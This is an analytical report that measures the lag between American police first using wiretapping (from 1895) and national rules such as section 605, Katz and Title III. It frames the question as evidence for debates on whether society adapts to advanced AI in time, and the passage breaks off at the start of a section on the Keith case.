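# How Long Institutions Take to Catch Up with New Surveillance Capabilities

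## The claim that society adapts in time, and how to test it

A surveillance capability is a technical means for a government to listen to people, locate them or collect records about them. American police have tapped telephones since the 1890s. They later began using the pen register, which records the numbers someone dials, then radio beepers and GPS trackers on cars, and then the location records that cell phones generate. Courts and Congress have responded with rulings and statutes, in some cases decades after officials began using a method. The lag is the number of years between a start date, such as the first police use of a method, and an end date, such as the first nationwide law on it. People who study very different technologies are interested in these lags because a common reply to fears about any new technology is that society will adjust before the harm gets out of hand.

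*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a careful version of that reply. It says that new technologies bring new risks, and that over time "society typically adapts to the risks". Its examples are pedestrian road collisions and the number of smokers in the United Kingdom, both of which rose and then fell.

### What the claim covers and what it leaves open

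They define adaptation as changes that reduce the expected harm from a technology without changing the technology or its spread. They describe a series of stages in which a capability is developed, spreads to users and is put to a harmful use, which causes an initial harm and then a wider impact. Measures that act on development or spread count as modifying the capability. Adaptation acts on the later stages, where people can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write spear phishing emails, which trick particular employees into giving away access to a company's systems. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot the emails (defense), and keep some false documents on its servers so that whatever the thief sells is worth less (remedy).

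Legal limits on surveillance fit this scheme. Requiring police to get a judge's permission to tap a phone lets them keep the wiretap but makes abusive taps harder to carry out. Citizens adapt too, by encrypting their calls or saying less on the phone. The time courts and Congress take to respond therefore measures only the official part of adaptation, and a society could in principle adapt faster than its institutions do.

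"Typically adapts" gives no timescale, and the two British examples show why that matters. Pedestrian deaths reached a post-war peak of 3,183 in 1966, according to the Department for Transport's *Facts on Pedestrian Casualties* (2015). They took 47 years to fall by seven-eighths, to 398 in 2013. Some of the fall may reflect less walking, since the average person made 292 trips a year on foot in the mid-1990s and 203 in 2013. Progress has since slowed. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025) puts deaths at 405 in 2010 and 409 in 2024. People walked further in 2024, however, so the death rate still fell, from 34 to 27 per billion miles walked.

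Adapting to smoking has taken even longer. Smoking among British women peaked at 45 percent in the mid-1960s, according to *Smoking Statistics Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) from the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health. About sixty years later, 10.6 percent of UK adults still smoked, or about 5.3 million people, according to the Office for National Statistics's *Adult smoking habits in the UK* (2025). Bernardi and colleagues themselves note that society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. Both examples support "typically adapts", but they support "adapts in time" only if a couple of generations is soon enough.

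They expect that adequate adaptation to AI will need deliberate action and considerable investment, and they warn that AI may raise problems, some of them irreversible, faster than society can respond. The words "in time" are not theirs. *Always Account for Adaptation*, an online essay that reasons from the COVID-19 pandemic, makes a more confident case. Most societies responded to the virus, many of them aggressively, though early in 2020 it was easy to assume that they would be passive as it spread. The essay concludes that people do react when a threat is immediate, that their reactions are clumsy and burdensome, and that much of a technology's impact takes the form of that burden. The large exception is that adaptation could fail where capabilities are secret, sudden and concentrated in few hands.

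On the skeptical side, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that past adaptation proves improvement is possible, but says this doesn't settle whether safeguards will be adequate in a given case. Institutions can improve every year and still fall further behind new capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that human and institutional responses may not speed up when AI progress does, though fast progress might also spur reform. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how fast institutions adapt, and past lags are among the few hard data on that question.

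### Three meanings of "in time"

For a method of surveillance, "in time" can mean at least three things, and each calls for different evidence.

In the strictest sense, society adapts "in time" if it makes a rule before the method becomes routine. A method is routine once ordinary investigators, not just a few specialists, use it in ordinary cases. Yearly counts of its use are the best evidence of this, but agency manuals and purchasing records help when there are no counts. Timing matters because routine use gives people a stake in the method. Police forces train officers and sign contracts, and prosecutors win convictions that a later rule might put in doubt.

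A looser meaning of "in time" is that the rule came while the method was still in use. A ruling on a device that police have already dropped protects nobody from that device, and the people whom police watched in the meantime gain nothing from it. It may still have value as precedent. In the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), for instance, the justices reasoned about one kind of phone location record mainly from a 2018 ruling on another kind.

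"In time" can also mean that the rule changed what officials did. After a ruling, they might start asking judges for permission, use the method less, or give it up. They might also carry on as before, or switch to a similar method that the rule does not cover. This is the hardest test to apply, since agencies seldom publish how often they use a method, and use can fall for reasons unrelated to law, such as when a cheaper method appears.

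A rule can pass one test and fail the others. If Congress acts early but agencies ignore the statute, the rule came before routine use and achieved nothing. If the Supreme Court acts forty years late, police may still change their practice within weeks. A yes-or-no answer to "did society adapt in time?" would not distinguish between these cases.

### Why surveillance law is a useful test, and an odd one

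For most technologies, nobody can say when the harm began or when the response arrived, but surveillance law is better documented. Court rulings and statutes are dated, and judges' opinions usually describe what the police did and when. Some methods also have official counts, such as the Wiretap Report on eavesdropping in criminal investigations, which the Administrative Office of the US Courts publishes every year. These counts need to be read with care. In *US Wiretap Data Getting Worse*, Sanchez (2012) calls this one the "tiny tip" of electronic surveillance and finds that the total in the headlines was consistently 600 to 700 wiretap orders too low.

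Lawyers agree that a lag exists. Stephen Smith (2018), in *The Carpenter Chronicle*, describes how criminals adopt a new technology, police build investigative tools on it, and legislators and judges then adapt the law. He sees "a significant lag time" between the police tools and the legal changes, and says it grows because legislators and judges do not coordinate their responses.

Surveillance is an odd test because the government is both the user and the rule-maker. Unlike a speed limit, which restrains drivers, a limit on wiretapping restrains the state's own police, and the state's own lawyers may oppose it in court. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a reason to expect delay. States govern more effectively when they can see more of what citizens do, so each wave of technology increases what they see, while the corrections that would restore privacy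 "arrive late". Secrecy also contributes to delay, because the target of a wiretap may never find out about it, whereas a pedestrian knows that a car has hit him. Government surveillance is secret and concentrated in few hands, so it meets two of the three conditions under which even the optimistic essay on COVID-19 predicts that adaptation will fail.

Other features should shorten the lag. The United States had a constitutional limit on searches before any of these technologies existed, and judges independent of the police can enforce it. A government can also order its own employees to stop without persuading an industry or a foreign state. On balance, the pressures toward delay look stronger, which would make surveillance a difficult test of the claim that society adapts in time. A long lag here is better evidence about technologies that governments want for themselves than about those,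 like cars, that visibly harm voters.

The documented cases are also a biased sample, because they include only methods that became public and were contested in court. Methods that stayed secret, or that no defendant challenged, provide no dates, and their lags may well be longer.

### The legal background

Surveillance rules in the United States rest on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and sets conditions on warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine* (2014) begins its history of the amendment with eighteenth-century British officials, who used general warrants in England and similar orders in the American colonies to search homes with little or no suspicion. Americans ratified the amendment in 1791 to keep their new federal government from doing the same.

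A warrant is a judge's permission to search. The judge may issue it only on probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to expect evidence of a crime in the place to be searched, and it must name what officers may search and seize. A statute may instead require a court order on a weaker showing, for example that the information would be relevant to an investigation. Such a law restricts a method without requiring a warrant.

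The warrant requirement applies only to searches, a term with a special legal meaning. For much of the twentieth century, the Supreme Court asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property, so it held in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) that a wiretap on lines outside a suspect's home was not a search. Iannacci's *Katz v. United States* (2018) recounts how the Court abandoned that approach nearly forty years later, in the 1967 case of a gambler whose phone booth calls the FBI had recorded. Since then, the usual question has been whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning that he expected privacy and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. If he did not, the Fourth Amendment does not regulate what the officers did, and any limit must come from a statute or state law. Much of the argument over each new technology is about whether people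 have such an expectation.

Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment does not protect information that a person has voluntarily given to someone else, such as a bank or phone company, so officials can obtain it without a warrant. The Supreme Court established the rule in the 1970s for bank records and dialed numbers (*Smith v. Maryland*), but in 2018 it declined to extend the rule to cell phone location records.

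When officers break the rules, the main sanction is exclusion, meaning the judge keeps the evidence out of the trial. The Supreme Court created a large exception in 1984. If officers relied in good faith on a warrant that later turns out to be invalid, prosecutors may still use what they found. A court can therefore condemn a method and leave the conviction standing, which weakens a defendant's reason to challenge the method.

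*Chatrie* illustrates how such a challenge reaches the Supreme Court. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and police used a warrant to make Google hand over data on phones that had been nearby. Prosecutors charged one of the phones' owners, Okello Chatrie, who asked the trial court to exclude the data. In 2022 that court found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. A panel of appeals court judges ruled in 2024 that no search had taken place. The full appeals court reheard the case in 2025, split seven to seven on that question, and upheld the trial court's decision to admit the evidence in a one-sentence ruling. The Supreme Court, which chooses most of its cases, then agreed to decide only whether the police had violated the Fourth Amendment. On June 29, 2026, seven years after the robbery, it held that there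 had been a search and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Each step depends on the one before. Police have to use a method, prosecutors have to rely on the results, the defendant has to learn of it and object, and the Supreme Court has to agree to hear the case. Methods whose results never reach a courtroom seldom get past the first step. A federal appeals court's ruling binds only the courts in its own group of states, and only a federal statute or a Supreme Court decision makes a rule for the whole country.

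### Four dates for every case

To compare methods as different as a wiretap and a phone's location record, one needs the same dates for each.

First use is the earliest documented use of the method by a US government body. Agencies rarely announce that they have started using a method, so the true first use may be earlier, and lags measured from this date are more likely to be too short than too long. Exposure is the date when a scandal, leak, press report or published court ruling made the practice widely known. Choosing this date takes some judgment because word often spreads gradually. The first national rule is the first federal statute or Supreme Court decision that restricts the method across the country, however weakly. The warrant rule is a nationwide requirement that the government get a warrant to use the method.

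The start date for measuring the delay is disputed. Institutions cannot respond to a capability they do not know about, so exposure seems the fairer starting point for evaluating legislators and judges. But the people under surveillance are harmed from first use, including during the years of secrecy. The end date is also open to dispute, because a weak first rule may do little more than authorize the practice.

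An invented case shows how much these choices matter. Suppose one city's police start using a scanner in 1990 that reads computer screens through the walls of houses. A newspaper reveals this in 2001. In 2008 Congress passes a law requiring police to get a court order, which judges must grant whenever police call the scan relevant to an investigation. In 2022 the Supreme Court holds that scanning is a search and requires a warrant.

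| Start date | Lag to first national rule (2008) | Lag to warrant rule (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| First use (1990) | 18 years | 32 years |
| Exposure (2001) | 7 years | 21 years |

An admirer and a critic of American institutions can look at the same events and correctly say that the institutions took seven years or 32 years to catch up. A lag therefore means little without its start and end dates.

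Applying the three tests requires more facts. If most large police forces owned a scanner by 1998, and a new type of screen made the device useless in 2015, then the 2008 statute would have come after scanning became routine but while police still did it, and the 2022 warrant rule would have come after the practice had ended. To tell whether the statute changed what police did, we would need to know how often they scanned before and after it, and whether they got the orders.

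Now suppose that the Supreme Court had never ruled. The case would still be open, and in December 2026 the lag from first use to a warrant rule would be known only to be 36 years or more. Leaving out open cases would make institutions look faster than they are, because the slowest cases are the most likely to still be open. It is better to record the lag as "at least 36 years" than as a final figure of 36, and this is enough to rank the case above every finished one with a shorter lag. A method that police adopted five years ago can't be ranked this way, because "at least 5 years" is compatible with almost any outcome.

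An open case also does not always mean that institutions are slow. Sometimes the Supreme Court or Congress has considered a warrant requirement and rejected it, as the Court did for dialed numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*. The lag then keeps growing for as long as that decision stands.

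## Police wiretapping of telephones, 1895 to 1968

### New York's secret taps

People tapped telegraph wires before telephones existed. In 1862, California made it a crime to intercept telegraph messages, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's history of eavesdropping in *Berger v. New York* (1967). Newspapers reportedly tapped one another's lines for stories, and other tappers intercepted racing results and sent them to bettors before the official results arrived.

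According to Jepsen (2023), a historian of technology, the New York Police Department began secretly listening to suspects' telephone calls in 1895. The New York Telephone Company cooperated fully, so the police could listen to any call in the city. This is the earliest documented police wiretapping, so this report dates first use to 1895.

In 1895, the year New York's police began tapping telephones, the state legislature extended an 1881 ban on tapping telegraph lines to cover telephones. It was unclear whether the ban applied to the police, and they did not seek clarification (Jepsen, 2014, *Reversing The Whispering Gallery of Dionysius*). They had no recording equipment, so they took notes by hand, and they never used the results in court because a trial would have revealed the operation. The telephone company eventually grew uneasy and began to require the police commissioner's written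 authorization for each tap. Police tapping continued for two decades despite the law.

The New York police's secret wiretapping program became public in 1916. Mayor John Purroy Mitchel had ordered an investigation of publicly funded orphanages, including Catholic ones, and a priest named William Farrell attacked the investigation in anonymous pamphlets. The city's charities commissioner asked the police to tap Farrell's phone. Farrell suspected the tap, so he and a superior discussed made-up plots on the phone. When investigators began asking about the plots, he went public. One of the police wiretappers, a Catholic who felt guilty about listening to a priest, also told a state senate committee about the program.

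A Brooklyn grand jury condemned Mayor Mitchel and his police commissioner, Arthur Woods, and came within one vote of indicting Mitchel, who lost the 1917 election largely because of the scandal. Woods avoided prosecution by arguing that the 1895 law let police tap phones to investigate crime, so he had to allege that the priests whose phones were tapped were criminals. The hearings also revealed that federal officials were behind some of the taps, including one on a New York firm they suspected of breaking the neutrality law by selling munitions abroad. The police department kept its wiretapping program.

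Illinois outlawed telephone tapping in 1895, and California extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1905. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), Justice Louis Brandeis listed 26 states that made it a crime to intercept telegraph or telephone messages. The telephone companies counted 28 in a brief in the same case. Few states are recorded as having enforced these laws against police, and under the ruling in *Olmstead*, the laws could not keep wiretap evidence out of federal court.

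### Olmstead: no trespass, no search

Olmstead ran a liquor-smuggling business in Seattle during Prohibition, when the Constitution banned alcohol sales from 1920 to 1933. The business employed at least fifty people, owned two seagoing ships and took in more than $2 million a year. Federal agents hired an experienced lineman to tap eight telephones in the smugglers' homes and offices. The agents listened for nearly five months and took notes that filled 775 typed pages. They attached their wires in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the suspects' houses, so they never entered a defendant's property.

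The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Howard Taft read the Fourth Amendment's list of what it protects, "persons, houses, papers, and effects", as referring to material things. The agents had entered no house or office and taken nothing away; they had only listened. In his view, the wires beyond a man's house were no more part of it than the highways outside, and a person who installs a telephone "intends to project his voice to those quite outside". Taft accepted that the Amendment protects a sealed letter in the mail, but he attributed this to the government's duty to carry letters and keep them closed, a duty it had not taken on for phone calls.

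Since there had been no search, the ordinary rule of evidence applied, under which a court does not ask how a party got its proof. The evidence was therefore admissible even though the agents had broken a 1909 Washington State law that made wiretapping a crime. Taft added that Congress could protect telephone calls by making intercepted messages inadmissible in federal trials, but that judges could not do so by giving the Fourth Amendment "an enlarged and unusual meaning".

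Brandeis thought judges had to do some of that work themselves. He argued that when the Amendment was written, a government could get at a man's private words only by force, by torturing him or breaking into his house, so the text names the things that force could reach. In his view, its purpose was to protect privacy, and courts should apply that purpose to whatever methods science supplied. He saw no real difference between a sealed letter and a phone call, and thought tapping was, if anything, worse than opening mail, because it exposed everyone who called the suspect or whom the suspect called. He predicted that the government might one day reproduce papers in court without removing them from the drawer. He and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes also argued that a court should not help the government profit from its officers' crimes, which Holmes called "dirty business".

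The two sides disagreed more about who should update old rules than about wiretapping itself. The government's lawyers conceded that if a tap counted as a search, the taps on Olmstead were unreasonable and the evidence inadmissible, so the case depended on the definition of a search. Several telephone companies argued in a brief that a tap was a search, and warned that a criminal law against tapping would not be enough if courts went on accepting the evidence.

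### The 1934 Act and the word "and"

Six years later, Congress passed a rule that covered police wiretapping, possibly without meaning to. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 provided that "no person" could, without the sender's authorization, "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents. The wording follows, almost phrase for phrase, a provision that Congress had written for radio messages in the Radio Act of 1927. The U.S. Supreme Court later remarked in *Berger* that "some say" the section was an answer to *Olmstead*, but it did not take the form Taft had suggested, because it mentioned neither police nor evidence. Jepsen describes it as a ban on tapping without a search warrant, but the section had no exception for warrants, and the Court in *Berger* read it as a prohibition without exceptions. On paper, this first national rule was therefore stricter than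 the later warrant rule.

*Prepared Statement of Hon. Edward H. Levi*, which Levi gave to a Senate committee in 1975 as attorney general, traces the Justice Department's wiretapping policy. In 1928 the attorney general forbade the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, to tap phones for any reason. The Prohibition agents, who did tap phones, then joined the department. In January 1931 the department allowed its bureaus to tap the lines of bootlegging syndicates, and in December it added other serious crimes where the need was great. Taps required a bureau chief's approval and consultation with an assistant attorney general, but not a judge's approval. After Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934, the department argued that the act did not apply to law enforcement officers.

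The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the department's argument in *Nardone v. United States* (1937). Frank Nardone and three others had stood trial in Manhattan for smuggling alcohol, and an investigator had read out excerpts from 72 tapped conversations. According to Time's *Boards & Bureaus*, the majority held that the Act covered federal officers too and that repeating a message in testimony counted as divulging it, so the evidence was inadmissible. In a second *Nardone* ruling two years later, the Court also excluded evidence that investigators had found by following up what they heard.

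These rulings nearly ended federal wiretapping for about two months in 1940. Attorney General Robert Jackson banned the practice in the department that March. But the section joined "intercept" and "divulge" with "and", and the department took this to mean that agents broke no law if they listened but told nobody outside the government. According to Levi, the Court had applied the Act only when an interception was followed by disclosure in court or to the public. In May President Franklin Roosevelt authorized wiretapping in matters of national defense, which began a separate history of warrantless taps for national security. In 1945 the FBI installed 519 telephone taps.

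Under this reading, the law perversely penalized the use of taps in open court, where a defendant could challenge them and a judge would examine them, but not taps kept secret within the government. Investigators could still use taps to gather leads, as long as prosecutors could show an independent source for the evidence. Secrecy had kept New York's taps out of the courts before 1928, and after 1937 federal law gave officials a reason to preserve that secrecy.

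### State police under a federal ban

In 1938 New York amended its constitution to protect people against unreasonable interception of their calls, but allowed a judge to authorize a tap on "reasonable ground to believe that evidence of crime" would result. Its police could then tap openly and use the results in state trials. In *Schwartz v. Texas* (1952), the Supreme Court let state courts admit wiretap evidence that section 605 kept out of federal courts.

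The compromise broke down in *Benanti v. United States* (1957). New York police, tapping under a state court order, learned of a delivery and stopped the suspect's brother, looking for narcotics but finding untaxed alcohol. They passed the case to federal prosecutors, who won a conviction. *Criminal Law*, a case note in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a federal court could not admit evidence that state officers alone had obtained in violation of section 605. The Court based its decision on the statute and again did not rule on the constitutional question. New York detectives could now tap telephones with a state court's permission, but federal law forbade them to describe the taps in testimony.

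Manhattan's district attorney, Frank Hogan, complained to the Senate in 1962 that the 1934 Act barred his office from using its taps in court, and named nine underworld figures he said it could not have convicted without wiretaps. In 1967 a presidential commission on crime reported that wiretapping had been the mainstay of New York's campaign against organized crime until the federal rulings, and that some offices had since come to rely chiefly on hidden microphones. Section 605 of the Act covered intercepted calls but not hidden microphones, so the federal rule changed police behavior partly by moving officers to a method it did not cover.

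The best survey of police practice in these years was *The Eavesdroppers* (1959), by Samuel Dash and two colleagues. It included a poll in which Brooklyn's district attorney, Edward Silver, asked New York prosecutors about the taps that judges had authorized between 1942 and 1954. Larceny, extortion, coercion and blackmail accounted for almost half of them, organized gambling for about 11 percent, and bribery and corruption for 10 percent. The Supreme Court cited these figures in 1967 against the claim that investigators could not fight organized crime without eavesdropping. The figures only partly support the Court's point, because extortion is a staple of organized crime and the poll could not count the taps that police made without asking a judge. In 1965 the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, complained in *The Wire Tapping Problem Today* that many courts did not even try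 to control the taps they approved. It wanted Congress to keep and strengthen the federal ban.

By 1967, according to the Supreme Court, 36 states prohibited wiretapping, but 27 of them allowed some form of authorized interception. Only seven prohibited hidden microphones, and six of those let courts authorize them.

### Berger and Katz

Under *Olmstead*, the legality of a listening device depended on its physical position, which later cases showed had little to do with privacy. In 1942 the Court allowed agents to press a device against an office wall because they had not entered the office next door. In 1961 it excluded what police heard through a foot-long spike microphone because the spike had penetrated the defendant's side of the building and touched a heating duct. In both cases officers listened to private conversations from next door.

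Ralph Berger's case began when a bar owner, Ralph Pansini, complained that agents of New York's liquor authority had raided his bar because he would not pay a bribe. Wearing a hidden recorder, Pansini learned that a license cost $10,000 and that a lawyer could arrange it. A judge let investigators keep a microphone in the lawyer's office for 60 days and then another in a second man's office. The recordings implicated Berger as a go-between. Prosecutors agreed that they had no case against him without the recordings.

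In June 1967 the Court struck down the New York statute under which the judge had acted. It held that the Fourth Amendment protects conversations and that capturing them with an electronic device is a search. It then set out the statute's defects by comparing it with a case in which the Court had approved a recording because the judges' order was narrow and precise. The majority wrote that the law in general "has not kept pace with these advances in scientific knowledge". Justice William O. Douglas welcomed the ruling because he thought it implicitly overturned *Olmstead*.

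In December 1967, *Katz v. United States* abandoned the *Olmstead* test, under which there was no search unless agents physically entered a protected place. FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a Los Angeles phone booth where Charles Katz placed bets. The government argued that the agents had good grounds for suspicion and listened only when Katz was in the booth. The Supreme Court agreed that a judge could properly have authorized the operation, but held that the agents' own restraint was no substitute for a judge's approval. It left open whether the same rule applied in national security cases.

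Under *Katz*, police could lawfully listen to people if they first got a warrant, and *Berger* had already described the kind of warrant they needed.

### Title III and its warrant

On June 19, 1968, President Lyndon Johnson signed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act. Title III of the Act makes it a crime to intercept calls or private conversations, but lets police do so with a judge's order when investigating serious crimes. Its provisions address the Court's objections to the New York law closely enough that the two can be compared side by side.

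| What the Court found wrong with New York's law | What Title III requires |
|---|---|
| No need to believe that any particular crime had occurred | Probable cause that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime on a statutory list |
| No description of the conversations sought | An order describing the type of communication and the crime it relates to |
| Two months of listening on a single showing of cause | At most 30 days per order |
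| Extensions whenever "in the public interest" | A new application and new findings for each extension |
| No duty to stop once police had what they wanted | Listening must end when police achieve the authorized objective |
| No notice to the target, and no showing of why secrecy was necessary | Notice within 90 days of the end of the tap, unless a judge postpones it for good cause |
| No account to the judge of what police had recorded | Recordings go to the judge, who seals them |

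Title III requires more than an ordinary search warrant does. Police must explain why normal investigation has failed or would be too dangerous, and must try not to listen to conversations unrelated to the crime. Judges and prosecutors must report wiretaps, which is why annual counts exist. Title III does not cover pen registers, because they do not capture what callers say, and Levi noted that it did not change the president's powers in national security cases.

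The last step, from *Katz* to Title III, took only six months. Several things made it quick, but most of them would not help with a harm that the authorities did not want to regulate.

The drafting was easy because the Court had already done much of it. Smith, a former judge, blames long lags on poor coordination between courts and legislatures. This case would be an exception, since the Court listed the defects and Congress removed them. The debate was also old. Hogan testified in 1962 about bills that would have permitted interception under court supervision, and Congress had heard similar requests for years without changing the 1934 Act. Counted from the Senate hearings, the lag was at least six years, and most of the argument took place during that time.

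The more important reason is that police and prosecutors wanted the law. *Berger* and *Katz* had put state eavesdropping statutes in doubt, and section 605 had barred tapped calls from federal trials since 1937. On June 17, 1968, two days before Johnson signed the Act, the U.S. Supreme Court barred tapped calls from state trials as well in *Lee v. Florida*, a case about Orlando police who had listened in on a shared telephone line. Title III therefore lifted a ban for law enforcement. In 1969, Time's *The New Line on Wiretapping* wrote that the Act had "expressly legalized electronic eavesdropping for the first time".

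Albanese (1980), in *Wiretapping and the Crime Control Ideology*, argues that the Justice Department manipulated public opinion during the 1960s to build support for wiretapping. That argument fits the later 1960s badly. In June 1965 Johnson restricted federal wiretapping to national security cases, and according to the website Today in Civil Liberties History he later proposed a federal law against wiretapping. He then signed a crime bill that authorized it. Whatever part the department played, public support for a tough crime law was strong enough to pass a measure the president had opposed.

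### Restraint or permission

The yearly counts show how often police used the new power. The first six rows are from *Title III Wiretap Orders*, a compilation of official figures to 2018 by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group. The 2023 and 2025 figures come directly from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, including its *Wiretap Report 2025*.

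| Year | Federal orders | State orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 0 | 174 | 174 |
| 1971 | 285 | 531 | 816 |
| 1980 | 81 | 483 | 564 |
| 1990 | 324 | 548 | 872 |
| 2000 | 479 | 711 | 1,190 |
| 2015 | 1,403 | 2,745 | 4,148 |
| 2023 | 1,129 | 972 | 2,101 |
| 2025 | 873 | 862 | 1,735 |

Federal judges neither granted nor refused any wiretap applications in 1968, so Johnson's officials seem to have made none. Richard Nixon promised during that year's campaign to take full advantage of the law, and federal orders rose from 33 in 1969 to 285 in 1971. The 1968 total is a poor baseline because it covers only half a year and, according to Time, courts in only four states. The number of orders grew fivefold from 1971 to its peak in 2015.

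The counts exclude foreign intelligence taps, calls that one party agreed to let police record, and most pen registers, according to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). Sanchez found that earlier headline totals were hundreds of orders too low. The number of orders is also only a rough measure of how much police intercept. The average tap in 2025 ran for 47 days, and police in Hampden, Massachusetts, intercepted 315,815 messages with a single 98-day tap.

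No reliable count exists for the years before 1968, when most police taps were secret, so nobody can say whether Title III reduced tapping overall. Judges have rarely refused applications. EPIC's figures add up to 73,006 orders granted and 44 applications denied from 1968 to 2018, or about one refusal for every 1,660 requests. The ACLU would have taken this as confirmation of its 1965 complaint, but the low denial rate does not by itself show that judges were careless, because prosecutors who expect a judge to read an application carefully may not submit a bad one.

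In *Berger* (1967), the Supreme Court objected to letting police listen for two months after showing cause only once. Police must now justify each extension of a wiretap, but the law doesn't limit its total length. In 2025, judges in California and New York each extended a drug wiretap ten times. One ran for 330 days and the other for 327. Judges granted 1,242 extensions that year.

Cost is a more certain restraint. The average tap in 2025 cost $92,963, and someone has to listen to the calls live to leave out the irrelevant ones. That alone keeps wiretaps to a small share of investigations. Prosecutors have mostly used them in drug cases, which accounted for 79 percent of orders in 2015 and still 51 percent in 2025.

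Wiretap orders have fallen by 58 percent since 2015, though Title III's basic requirements have not changed. The Administrative Office attributes part of the latest drop to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which cleared a backlog of wiretap cases in 2024 and whose orders fell from 1,157 to 416. Encryption may also have made wiretaps less useful. Police encountered it in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them. The decline is therefore weak evidence of how well the law restrains wiretapping.

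Title III is best described as a conditional permission for police to wiretap. Before it, federal law forbade police to use wiretaps in court but in practice let them tap in secret. Since then, police who want to use a tap as evidence have had to persuade a judge to approve it, record what they hear and eventually tell the target. Congress replaced a strict rule that officials evaded with a looser one they had reason to follow, because following it let them use their evidence in court. This was probably an improvement for people whom police would otherwise have tapped in secret, but it was not for people whose own words the old ban would have kept police from using to prosecute them.

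### The lags

The New York scandal exposed police wiretapping in 1916, when it put the practice on the front pages. Exposure could also be dated to 1928, because a local scandal gave Congress little reason to act, while *Olmstead* made it known nationwide that federal agents tapped phones and that only Congress could stop them. The first national rule is section 605, in 1934. The Justice Department thought it exempted law enforcement, and an official who agreed would date the rule from *Nardone* in 1937. The warrant rule dates from *Katz* in 1967, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1968.

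| Start date | To section 605 (1934) | To *Nardone* (1937) | To *Katz* (1967) | To Title III (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use (1895) | 39 years | 42 years | 72 years | 73 years |
| New York scandal (1916) | 18 years | 21 years | 51 years | 52 years |
| *Olmstead* (1928) | 6 years | 9 years | 39 years | 40 years |

The federal government took over the telephone system during the First World War, and in October 1918 Congress made it a crime to tap a line "without authority" while government control lasted. This was two years after the scandal and 23 years after first use. Counting the statute as the first national rule could shorten the first column, but it is a poor candidate because it did not cover officials acting with authority and it lapsed when the companies got their lines back in 1919. It does show that Congress could legislate on wiretapping within months when the government's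 own operations were at stake.

The national response came too late by the strictest meaning of "in time", which requires a rule before the method becomes routine. The Court wrote in *Berger* that wiretaps had been the main source of information for police prosecutions during Prohibition, which ended the year before Congress passed section 605. The response does meet the looser standard of a rule made while the method is still in use, since police were still tapping phones when both rules arrived, and still are.

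Secrecy explains only part of the delay. The public learned of wiretapping from front-page stories 21 years after police first used it, but the warrant rule took another 51 years. For 39 of those, a Supreme Court decision that a wiretap was not a search blocked the rule.

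## Wiretapping for national security, 1940 to the present

*Katz* and Title III both left national security wiretaps under the control of the president and the attorney general, where Franklin Roosevelt had placed them in 1940. By 1968 the FBI had run such taps for 28 years without a judge's approval.

### Roosevelt's exception

Roosevelt sent Attorney General Robert Jackson a confidential memorandum on May 21, 1940, two months after Jackson had banned wiretapping at the Justice Department. The president accepted the Supreme Court's *Nardone* rulings for ordinary cases and wrote that government wiretapping was "almost bound to lead to abuse of civil rights". But he was convinced that the Court had never meant its rulings to cover "grave matters involving the defense of the nation". He authorized Jackson to approve taps case by case on people suspected of subversive activities, including suspected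 spies, and asked him to keep the taps to a minimum and limit them to aliens as far as possible.

Those two limits lasted six years. In 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Harry Truman to renew the authority. In his letter, Clark quoted Roosevelt's memorandum but left out the sentence asking that wiretaps be kept to a minimum and limited as far as possible to aliens. He also asked Truman to add cases "vitally affecting the domestic security". Truman signed it. A White House aide noticed the omission in 1950, but Truman left the wider authority in place.

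### Political targets

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists inside the United States. The Senate responded by setting up an investigating committee under Frank Church of Idaho, which published its main findings in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The committee found that every administration from Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had permitted, and sometimes encouraged, agencies to handle essentially political intelligence.

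Truman's White House received reports on a former Roosevelt aide's efforts to influence appointments. Under John F. Kennedy, the FBI tapped a congressional staff member, three executive branch officials, a lobbyist and a Washington law firm. Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved taps on Martin Luther King's home and offices in October 1963, initially for a 30-day trial, but the tap on the home ran until April 1965. Lyndon Johnson received reports from FBI taps and microphones on political activity at the 1964 Democratic convention. Between 1969 and 1971, the Nixon administration tapped 17 people, four of them journalists, to find the source of press leaks. The tap on Morton Halperin lasted 21 months and continued after he had left the government and begun advising a Democratic presidential candidate.

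The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worked on a larger scale. The committee found that from 1947 to 1975 the agency obtained millions of private telegrams through a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies. From 1967 to 1973 it also searched its intercepts for the names of about 1,200 Americans, many of them antiwar or civil rights activists. These numbers are probably minimums, because surveillance records were not always filed where a court or investigator would look for them. The FBI, for example, kept the records of the 17 Nixon taps out of its normal index.

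Officials expanded wiretapping in small steps, from suspected spies to domestic groups that might have foreign backers, and finally to the president's critics. Nobody outside the executive branch reviewed any of the taps, so nobody was in a position to object when their purpose changed.

### Keith and the question it left open

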